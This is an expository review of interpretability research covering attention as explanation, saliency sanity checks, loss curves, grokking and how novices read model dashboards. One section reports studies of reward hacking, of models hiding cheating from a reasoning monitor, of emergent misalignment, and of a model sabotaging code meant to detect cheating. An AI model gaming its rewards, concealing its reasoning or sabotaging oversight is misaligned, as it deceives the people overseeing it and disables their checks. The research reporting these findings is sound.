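Wiegreffe and Pinter object more generally that "existence does not entail exclusivity". They regard attention as providing an explanation of a prediction, not the only possible one. The model reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number, but the model still computed one particular set. Jain and Wallace reply that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the score, and that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them, though they allow that others may be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

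Wiegreffe and Pinter are right on the logical point that an unchanged prediction does not prove the original weights were irrelevant. Suppose a review contains both "boring" and "dreadful", and either word is enough for a low score. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, but that doesn't mean neither word mattered.

But this defence supports only the claim that the model gave the position of "waste" a large weight, not that the model rated the review low because of that word. If the vector at that position contains the tone of the whole review, the weight could be an accurate record of the calculation and still overstate the word's importance.

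The two papers' positions are closer than their titles imply, and much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. If an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations doesn't count against it, and Wiegreffe and Pinter add that only tests with people could judge its quality. If it has to be faithful, they agree that Jain and Wallace's demand for exclusivity makes sense, and that their own adversarial models should worry anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

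Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation, because nobody can change the attention weights while holding the rest of the network constant. This seems too strong for the models in the original dispute, since Jain and Wallace held the vectors fixed while they changed the weights. The objection is more serious for a transformer, where changing the weights in an early layer changes the vectors in every later one.

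### Attribution methods and the choice of task

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had skipped the obvious question of why researchers used attention as explanation when attribution methods already existed. Most of these researchers wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and they were usually developers who cared about faithfulness. Attribution methods are designed to identify those words, and a developer can compute gradients with only one line of code and one extra backward pass through the model. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients.

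They distinguish two quantities that a gradient display can show. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed, while saliency is how much the actual input contributed. If a model's output is 3 times an input, and that input is 0, the sensitivity is 3 but the saliency is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the saliency in this case. A well-trained model's gradient can be close to zero even for an input that matters, so a refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

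Their recommendation applies to a particular goal and user. They think attention may be useful for other purposes, and they cite an experiment in which attention trained to match human judgements helped people finish a task faster. They also warn that a list of word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense", because it cannot show how the words interact.

A recent comparison makes the advantage of attribution methods look smaller than Bastings and Filippova suggested. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested nine ways of scoring words, including random scores, on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. One test kept mainly the high-scoring words and measured how well this preserved the model's output. For Llama, attention from the last layer averaged 0.493, compared with 0.500 to 0.505 for four gradient-based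 methods and 0.427 for random scores. The opposite test removed the high-scoring words and measured how much the output changed. Attention averaged 0.768, no better than random scores (0.779) and well below the gradient-based methods (0.864 to 0.887).

Attention therefore did almost as well as gradients in one test and failed the other. The differences were smaller for Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the words, so none was good at finding a few decisive words. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on the removal test for both models. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes an earlier method of the same kind, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and ignores negative gradients.

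In their review, Bibal and colleagues also attribute the conflicting results to differences in the tasks researchers tested. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that when a recurrent model classifies a single text, its attention works much like a simple gate, and changing the weights has little effect. When the model has to relate two texts, as in translation, changing the weights makes it perform much worse, and attention agrees better with other measures of importance. The original dispute concentrated on single-text tasks, where the evidence for attention as explanation is weakest.

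The review also separates explaining one prediction from describing a model's general behaviour. Several studies found attention heads in BERT and GPT-2 that consistently follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. These findings help describe the model as a whole, but they don't explain why it gave a particular answer. Bibal and colleagues concluded that the field still lacked a common set of tests and had not settled how to measure faithfulness. A later survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), also calls attempts to settle the debate inconclusive.

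### Perfect performance with uninformative attention

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) approached the question mathematically in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They chose a task with a known solution, continuing a string of brackets so that every bracket closes correctly. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". A person would solve this by looking back to the last bracket still open, so one might expect a heatmap of a successful model to highlight that bracket.

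They proved that a two-layer transformer does not need to attend in this way. Their proof assumes that the first layer records only each bracket's type and nesting depth. A completed pair such as "[ ]" should have no effect on what follows, so a perfect model must give the same answer however many completed pairs are inserted. If each pair added even a little to the result of the attention step, enough pairs would outweigh the contribution of the bracket that is still open. The contributions of an opening bracket and its partner must therefore cancel exactly.

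This condition applies to the attention weights and value vectors together. If the two brackets in a pair have opposite value vectors, they cancel even when the model gives every bracket the same weight. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniform attention can solve the task for strings of any length. Its heatmap would be one flat colour, and a viewer might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model had learned nothing about brackets.

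Ordinary training also produced varied patterns. Wen and colleagues trained the same small model from 40 random starting points and compared the heatmaps for one string of 16 brackets. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. The average squared difference between two heatmaps was 2.20 (2.27 for models without information about position), compared with 2.85 for random heatmaps. When the researchers fixed the first layer in advance, the difference fell to 0.24, so limits on a model's design can make its attention much more consistent.

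The proof is stronger than Jain and Wallace's search in one respect, because it covers complete models whose weights nobody has altered by hand. It shows that a heatmap alone cannot reveal what method a model uses. It does not establish how often this happens in large language models, and Wen and colleagues say that interpretable patterns can still emerge.

### Moving attention in generative language models

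Most of the original experiments used classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) examines the question in models that generate text. It focuses on function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), which some researchers think help a model carry information across a sentence. If these tokens are useful because the model attends to them, increasing that attention should help the model use earlier text.

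The researchers added a fixed amount to the score of every function token before softmax, in all layers and heads. With the largest amount, the average weight on function tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, not shares of the model's total attention. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances but got worse at some longer ones, with almost no net effect. A larger Llama model got worse, though that result comes from only two runs.

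In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, adding commas at clause boundaries lowered the probability of the target word by 0.007, while adding random words lowered it by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. The comparison is imperfect because the random words also went in random places rather than at clause boundaries.

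Dangal and Shakya also gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and Llama 1B in 58.5%. Attention fell by 82% over that distance in OPT and by 90% in Llama, so the model whose attention faded less also retrieved more. The researchers present the results as evidence that the rate of fading does not predict retrieval, but this comparison does not support that conclusion, and two models are too few to show that the rate does predict it.

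The intervention is better evidence, but it was tested only on models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, while several of the null results concern much longer distances. They also pushed every head in the same direction, so harm from some heads could have hidden benefits from others. The results are a reason to distrust averages of attention across a whole model, but they are weaker evidence about any single head.

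### Learning which heads to use

The best recent evidence in attention's favour comes from treating the heads separately. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) set out to predict which parts of a text a language model had used for its answer. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini gave the length of a player's shortest field goal from a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 gave large weights to his three field-goal distances (27, 21 and 25 yards), while two other heads gave large weights to apparently unrelated parts of the report. A viewer shown only one of these heatmaps could get a very good or a very bad impression of what the model had used.

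Their method gives each head a coefficient that reflects how useful its attention is for this purpose. To score a sentence, the method multiplies each head's attention to the sentence by that head's coefficient and adds up the results. They find the coefficients by deleting random parts of many training texts, recording how much the probability of the model's answer changes, and choosing the values that best predict those changes. For a new text, the method needs only the attention weights, which the model has already computed.

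Cohen-Wang and colleagues then checked the scores against further deletions. The method was about as accurate as methods that repeat many deletions for every new text, and several times faster. It worked even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate. Using the method to cut unimportant passages from the material supplied with a question also improved the models' answers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses 1,152 attention values to predict how much blocking one region of an image would change a given passage of the model's reasoning.

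These results show that attention weights contain much information about influence. They do not justify the ordinary heatmap, because choosing which heads to use requires deletion experiments, and the final scores are no longer attention weights.

Other researchers still defend using attention directly as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and uses its attention to sentences to explain each prediction. To support these explanations, the paper reports how predictions change when the most heavily weighted sentences are removed. This test is sensible if the researchers also remove other sentences for comparison, as Serrano and Smith did.

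### The senses of explanation that survive

Attention weights still explain a model in the sense of partial transparency, because none of the experiments in the dispute contradicts their accuracy as a record of one step in the calculation. They can also help describe what a head generally does, although the bracket models show that a model may have an ability even when the expected attention pattern is missing.

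Attention can also provide a plausible explanation. In Vashishth and colleagues' study, people judged whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction, and their judgements agreed closely with one another. Plausibility is the weakest sense of explanation for anyone who has to rely on the model, because researchers have trained models whose attention maps do not reveal the words the models use.

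Attention ranks words by influence fairly well only in simple models that do not mix words before the attention step, and in large language models after researchers have used deletions to calibrate the heads. A raw heatmap of a large language model meets neither condition, yet most newcomers would take its colours to show influence. No one in this dispute defends the strongest claim, that the highlighted words are the one true reason for a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter explicitly reject it.

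## What a training dashboard leaves out and how novices read it

An attention heatmap covers one step of one prediction, while each point on a loss curve averages a very large number of predictions. People who train models have good reasons to watch that average, but it is a poor description of what a model can do.

### What loss curves are good for

A loss curve is a quick way to catch faults. An untrained model's loss should start near that of an even guess among all its tokens, as Willison's did. A much higher first value suggests a bug. If the loss later climbs and does not recover, training has diverged, often because each step changes the model too much. A loss that drops implausibly fast may mean that the answers have leaked into the inputs. Comparing the training and validation losses also helps to catch overfitting. (Many courses call these plots learning curves, but that name can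 also mean a plot of performance against the amount of training data, which is a different thing.)

Developers also use the losses of small models to predict those of larger ones, which cost far more to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, describe the most widely used formula, which in simplified notation is:

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

L is the loss, p is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and d is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from small training runs. If a were 0.3, doubling the number of parameters would cut the middle term by 19% and leave the other two unchanged.

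Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. The formula's accuracy depended mainly on how thoroughly they had tuned settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no pattern. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and they got an accurate formula only with 256.

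On a dashboard, one small model's loss curve may lie below another's just because its settings happened to be better. Only 7.9% of random settings brought the smallest models within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models of 134 million parameters.

### How well loss predicts abilities

The best evidence that loss also predicts abilities comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. In the three longest training runs, the rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.80 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to −0.996 on trivia questions. (It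 is negative because scores rise as loss falls.)

Some abilities appeared only late. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. A newcomer who watched the loss fall steadily from 2.8 to 2.3 would probably assume the model was getting better at exams, even though its scores were still at chance. The 2.2 threshold applies only to these models, because the loss depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens.

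*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compares loss on general text with loss on the correct answers to test questions, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. Models trained on the same data followed nearly the same curve, even when one was a transformer and the other was Mamba, a design without attention. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Mamba never scored above chance on one set of science questions, although its loss on the correct answers fitted the predicted curve well. A model can give the right option a higher probability than before and still give a wrong option a higher probability than the right one.

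Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are more doubtful. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were erratic, got worse, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. On a question-answering task, measuring validation loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two sets of training data looked better.

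The 39% refers to tasks that closely fit a particular kind of formula, so loss may still be informative about some of the others. In one case, a task appeared to have no trend only because the models' losses were too close together. Together, these studies suggest that when the training data and validation text stay the same, a lower loss is good evidence that a model has improved overall, but much weaker evidence about its performance on any particular task, which is usually what a newcomer wants to know.

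### What the average hides

Suppose answers to arithmetic problems make up 1% of the tokens in a validation set, and their loss falls from 5.0 to 0.5. The model used to give each correct token a probability of about 0.7%, and now gives it about 61%. Yet the average loss over the whole set falls by only 0.01 × 4.5, or 0.045. A drop from, say, 2.500 to 2.455 is easy to miss on a dashboard, and a rise of less than 0.05 in the average loss on the other tokens would cancel it.

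Averaging can also make sudden changes look gradual. If four tokens' losses each drop abruptly from 4 to 1, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, the average falls in four smaller drops, with longer and longer gaps between them. With millions of tokens, the drops merge into a smooth curve that slowly flattens, although no single token's loss follows that curve.

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110 training runs of models with up to 6 billion parameters. They found that the loss on an individual token typically stayed high, fell within a short period and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. Using only the timing of the drops and one typical shape, the researchers could reconstruct the slope of the overall loss curve. When they gave more weight to training samples that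 the model was ready to learn from, the validation loss fell 11% faster. The S-shaped curve they used only approximates the loss on each token, and the loss on some tokens rose during training, as if the model were forgetting them.

Even the loss on one token can combine several skills. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small model to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched the position of the digit in the answer. They could not tell from these groups when the model learned to carry, because the loss on a digit depends on both carrying and the skill specific to that digit's position.

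The researchers then split each change in loss by the direction in which the parameters had moved. For each direction, they multiplied the distance moved by the slope of the example's loss in that direction and added a correction for curvature. Grouping the examples again by these separate curves did pick out carrying. Some of the sudden improvements they found happened while the ordinary loss curve was nearly flat, so a flat curve does not prove that a model has stopped learning. The analysis needs copies of the model saved throughout training, which an ordinary dashboard does not provide.

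### Smoothing and axes

Dashboards usually let readers smooth a jagged curve. One common method draws each new point as a weighted average of the last drawn point and the latest measurement. If the last point gets 99% of the weight and the loss suddenly drops from 3 to 2, the drawn curve is still at 2.37 a hundred steps later. A single step with a loss of 10 would lift the curve only from 3 to 3.07, so a reader might miss it.

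Smoothing can make charts harder for specialists to interpret too. Du and colleagues read losses and scores off published charts for Meta's LLaMA models and found that the largest model scored worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. They suggested that smoothing might have distorted the early points, but they couldn't check without the saved models.

The choice of axes can change the impression just as much. Willison's loss fell to about 3.5 in 3,719 steps, and his overnight run lasted 142,862 steps. On an ordinary horizontal axis covering the overnight run, the first 3,719 steps take up less than 3% of the width, so the curve plunges and then looks flat. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, they take up 69%, and the same run looks like a long, fairly steady descent. On a vertical axis from 0 to 11, the arithmetic improvement of 0.045 would cover 0.4% of the height,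 but on one from 2.4 to 2.5 it would cover nearly half.

### Grokking

Sometimes a model fits its training data almost perfectly long before it can handle new examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave this delayed generalisation its name in *Grokking*, after they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around at 97, so 100 becomes 3, and 3 divided by 2 is 50 because 2 × 50 is 100. The researchers trained the model on half of all possible equations and tested it on the other half.

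Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then began to fall again. A student who had learned the usual rule would have correctly diagnosed overfitting at step 50,000, but might then have stopped training and concluded that the model could never learn division.

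Training for longer does not always help, however. On a more complicated formula, x³ + xy² + y, the model memorised its training examples but did not generalise within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the equations. A model with an almost perfect training curve may therefore go on to generalise or may not.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. They found that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added them using trigonometric identities. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) calls such mechanisms "structured Fourier circuits". Nanda and colleagues also found that the circuit had formed gradually, while the model still did badly on new examples. They could track its growth only with measurements they designed after working out how the finished model did the addition.

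Grokking depends heavily on the set-up. In Power and colleagues' experiments, it was most pronounced when the training set was barely large enough, and with more data the training and validation curves stayed closer together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss vary with the overall size of a model's weights. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) warns that similar curves can have different causes. In its simplified model, test accuracy can stay low even after the model has nearly learned the useful feature, because of leftover noise from fitting the training data.

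Large language models rarely produce the classic pair of training and test curves. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most of them go through their training data only about once, and that researchers usually test them on tasks other than predicting the next token. Comparing the two curves in the usual way therefore makes little sense.

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for something similar. They took pairs of sentences that test a model's grasp of grammar and checked whether the key phrase in each had appeared in a given stretch of the training text. They used the sentences whose phrases had appeared as a substitute training set and the others as a validation set. The models generalised late on all five grammatical patterns tested. An overall loss curve would not show this delay, because it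 does not separate the two groups.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models can have the same loss or test accuracy and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification, meaning that many different models can fit the training data and score about equally well on the usual test. They trained sets of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on altured images, such as pixelated ones. The accuracy of models that graded eye scans also varied more on scans from a type of camera missing from their training data. A clinic that chose one of those models by its test score could not have known how well it would work with a new camera.

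*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that such differences come from the different algorithms that models learn internally. It concludes that good results on standard tests are not enough to show that a widely used model is safe. The paper mainly argues for a research programme, but D'Amour and colleagues' experiments support its premise that models with equal scores can behave differently.

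*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) makes a similar point about language models. Among models with the same loss, larger ones did better on later tasks than smaller ones, and models trained in the standard way did better than models the researchers had deliberately trained to do badly on those tasks.

The result for larger models appears to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that size made no difference once the loss was the same. This is probably because the 2022 paper studied models whose loss had almost reached its minimum, where models with the same loss may still differ in other ways. Du and colleagues' models were still improving, so differences in their loss reflected differences in how much they had learned. Equal losses are therefore least informative when the curves have levelled off, which is when a newcomer might think the models had finished learning.

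### Misbehaviour that the charts do not show

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o and a version fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

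The loss in this kind of training measures only how closely the model reproduces the example answers. If it falls smoothly, the model is learning to write the code in the examples, whether that code is secure or not. A developer would have to suspect that a wider change was possible, then test the model on unrelated questions to discover it.

Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect without code, by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of their models' answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

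A reward curve can rise even if the model isn't getting better at its tasks. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rewards a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. The reward curve should therefore rise, but it can do so because the model is exploiting the scoring system. Suppose a model solves 40% of its programming tasks correctly throughout training and learns to trick the scoring system on another 50%. Its average reward climbs from 0.4 to 0.9, although it has become no better at programming.

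In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to make a program exit before the tests ran, which the scoring system counted as a pass. They found such tricks by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. When they also penalised the first model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A dashboard chart of suspicious reasoning would have shown a decline while the cheating continued.

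A model that learns to exploit its scoring can also start to misbehave in other ways. In an Anthropic study from November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents that described such exploits and then trained it on programming tasks where they worked. As the model learned to use them, it began to behave worse in unrelated tests. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. A reward curve can therefore rise while a model becomes less safe, though the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers chose tasks they knew a model could exploit.

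### How novices judge the models they build

Research on non-experts concerns accuracy more than loss. For *Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models*, Yang, Suh and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 people, including a botanist and an artist, who were building models for their own purposes without formal training in machine learning. They also interviewed 10 consultants whom some of these people had hired, and surveyed another 98 non-experts.

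Almost all the non-experts treated percentage accuracy as the only measure of success. None mentioned overfitting, and some put a model into use once its accuracy "looked good", unaware of likely problems. When a model performed poorly, the only remedy most of them knew was to add more data. The consultants checked for problems at each stage and watched their models for weeks after putting them into use.

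None of the non-experts interviewed doubted that their models were valid, and they trusted the results more than the consultants did. The consultants believed that clients' trust depended on how involved the clients were in building the model, so they showed them each new version. This suggests that watching a model improve may raise people's trust whether or not they understand it better, but the study did not test this.

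Nobody mentioned overfitting, but these are interviews and open-ended survey answers, so some people may have known about it without bringing it up. Overfitting also hardly mattered for some projects. One man had built a detector for household sounds that worked only in his own home, which was all he needed.

*What are they not telling me?* (Cinca, Costanza and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when novices do learn the basics. Twenty volunteers, most of them highly educated, took a tutorial of about two hours on four simple methods for sorting data into classes. The tutorial covered overfitting and testing on held-out data. Everyone who answered the question about why a model needs separate training and test data got it right, and the volunteers also discussed how biased data could affect a model. But when they had to choose between models, they picked the one with the highest accuracy.

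That choice was more reasonable than it sounds, because the tutorial taught people to measure accuracy on data the model had not trained on, and many practitioners would start with the same comparison. The volunteers were also not uniformly overconfident. Eleven said the accuracy a model needs might depend on its purpose, and one found the tutorial so easy that she became "a bit suspicious".

The clearest misunderstandings involved pictures. One diagram showed a method that classifies a new item by its k nearest neighbours. It helped four participants, but seven others were unsure what k meant and thought it was a fixed distance instead of a number of neighbours. Participants also liked a coloured map of how each method divided up the data, and described it as a way to "see inside" the algorithm, but eight of them still struggled to understand random forests, the most complicated of the four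 methods, after seeing its map.

Live numbers can also help novices investigate a model. *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues, 2021) describes 14 children aged 7 to 13 training image classifiers with a Google tool that displayed a confidence score for each class. The children used the scores to judge whether a model was confused, and they tested one another's models. The researchers recommend keeping such scores visible because they encourage experiments and discussion. A confidence score can be high when a model is wrong, but the children could check immediately by showing the camera another object. Someone watching a loss curve usually can't check what it means so quickly.

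None of these studies tested loss curves, and Cinca and colleagues left out neural networks. There seems to be no published controlled experiment on how non-experts read a loss curve, although one may exist in research on teaching. Such an experiment could show some people a loss curve and others only samples of the model's output, then ask everyone to predict what the model could do and say how sure they were. Including trained people would be useful, since data scientists have also placed too much trust in charts that explain a model's predictions.

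The findings on accuracy may not carry over to loss. Accuracy has a familiar scale that ends at 100%, so people feel able to judge whether 95% is good. Few newcomers would know whether a loss of 2.18 is good. This might make them more cautious, but it might also lead them to ignore the number and rely on the shape of the curve, which depends heavily on the axes and the smoothing.

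## Patterns that have misled interpretability researchers

A convincing picture can mislead even people who know the mathematics. Interpretability researchers have repeatedly found patterns that supported a persuasive but wrong account of how a model works, and they call these patterns interpretability illusions. They usually discovered the mistake by applying the same method where it should have found nothing, such as in a model with random weights.

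### Saliency maps of scrambled models

If a saliency map reflects what an image classifier has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output layer back to the input, and compared the new map with the original after each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new classifier until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a classifier does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

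Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the coarse features in a late layer. Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes gradients backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero along the way, which produces clean, sharp pictures. Those pictures hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird", so people can't catch this fault by looking at the map.

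Two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, had mixed results. The bird in their maps remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the pixels' scores, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the network's weights are. The digit therefore stands out in the map whether or not the network has been trained.

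Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that Guided Backpropagation was better than gradients at identifying regions that changed the prediction when blurred, and gave two reasons why the test conflicts with this result. The first is that the test rewards maps for changing, which favours noisy maps such as those from gradients. Even a map of random dots would get an excellent score. The second is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output, so an accurate map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation.

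The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then passed the randomisation test, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and looked different for a randomised model. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomisation, which fits the original explanation of why Guided Backpropagation failed.

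These criticisms are good reasons not to rank methods by this test. They do less to explain why a map would stay the same when every layer is random, since no learned lower layers remain to account for the similarity. Guided Backpropagation may show which of two objects a classifier uses, but its detailed picture of a single object is weak evidence of what the classifier has learned about that object.

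### Heatmaps that land on the right object

People often judge a medical heatmap by whether it highlights the diseased area. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map that does this better is also more faithful. They trained two classifiers to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained one normally and penalised the other when its Grad-CAM map failed to move with a cropped or flipped image. They did not use the tumours' outlines to train either classifier.

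With the penalty, the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of slices, up from 27%, and the share of highlighting inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Three tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. When the researchers restored pixels to a baseline image in order of brightness, the second classifier recovered its answer sooner (a score of 0.78 against 0.73). When they removed pixels in the same order, its maps did worse (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better). When they removed whole regions, both classifiers scored 0.57.

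These differences are no larger than the typical variation between the study's five groups of test patients, and the researchers used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed. The study shows that localisation can clearly improve without a clear gain in faithfulness, but these limits mean it can't show that faithfulness stayed the same.

The dataset may explain why the two can differ. Earlier researchers had shown that the tumour type can be predicted from parts of these scans outside the tumour, partly because of how the slices were selected. For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were more than 94% accurate, yet the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. Akter and colleagues did not establish that the classifiers were using the surroundings. But if a classifier does use them, a faithful heatmap should highlight them, and a radiologist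 who preferred a map centred on the tumour would be choosing the less faithful map.

### Neurons whose meaning changes with the dataset

Researchers often try to interpret a neuron, which is one number in a model's internal vectors, by collecting the inputs that give it the highest values. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using BERT's final layer, where each sentence has a vector of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that gave neuron 221 the highest values were about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. In Wikipedia passages, however, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

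To find out how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked for shared patterns in groups of ten. Some groups contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others the top sentences for a random direction, which is a random weighted combination of all 768 numbers. The rest contained sentences drawn at random. Two people annotated each group without knowing whether it was a top group or a random one.

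| Source of the ten sentences | Groups | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, but random directions produced them as often as neurons did. Each neuron also had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Finding a pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a special role or a single meaning.

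Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so sentences on one subject form clusters. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its vector. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to come from a few clusters and share a subject, but the same direction leads to different clusters in another region. Similarly, many of France's northernmost towns have Flemish names and many of Japan's have names of Ainu origin, although "north" means neither.

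Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. This happened for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels, but only about 6% of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. The researchers recommend checking any interpretation on several datasets.

### Activation patching and dormant pathways

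The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly show only what its value correlates with. To find out what a part of a model does, researchers can change its value and observe the model's output. In activation patching, they copy an internal value from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves one component's output during the first run and substitutes it during the second. If the model now completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris", that component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

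Researchers also patch single directions, because a component may store several kinds of information. If the first run's vector extends a distance p along a direction v of length 1, and the second run's vector extends a distance q, they add (p − q)v to the second vector. This gives the second vector the first run's value along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

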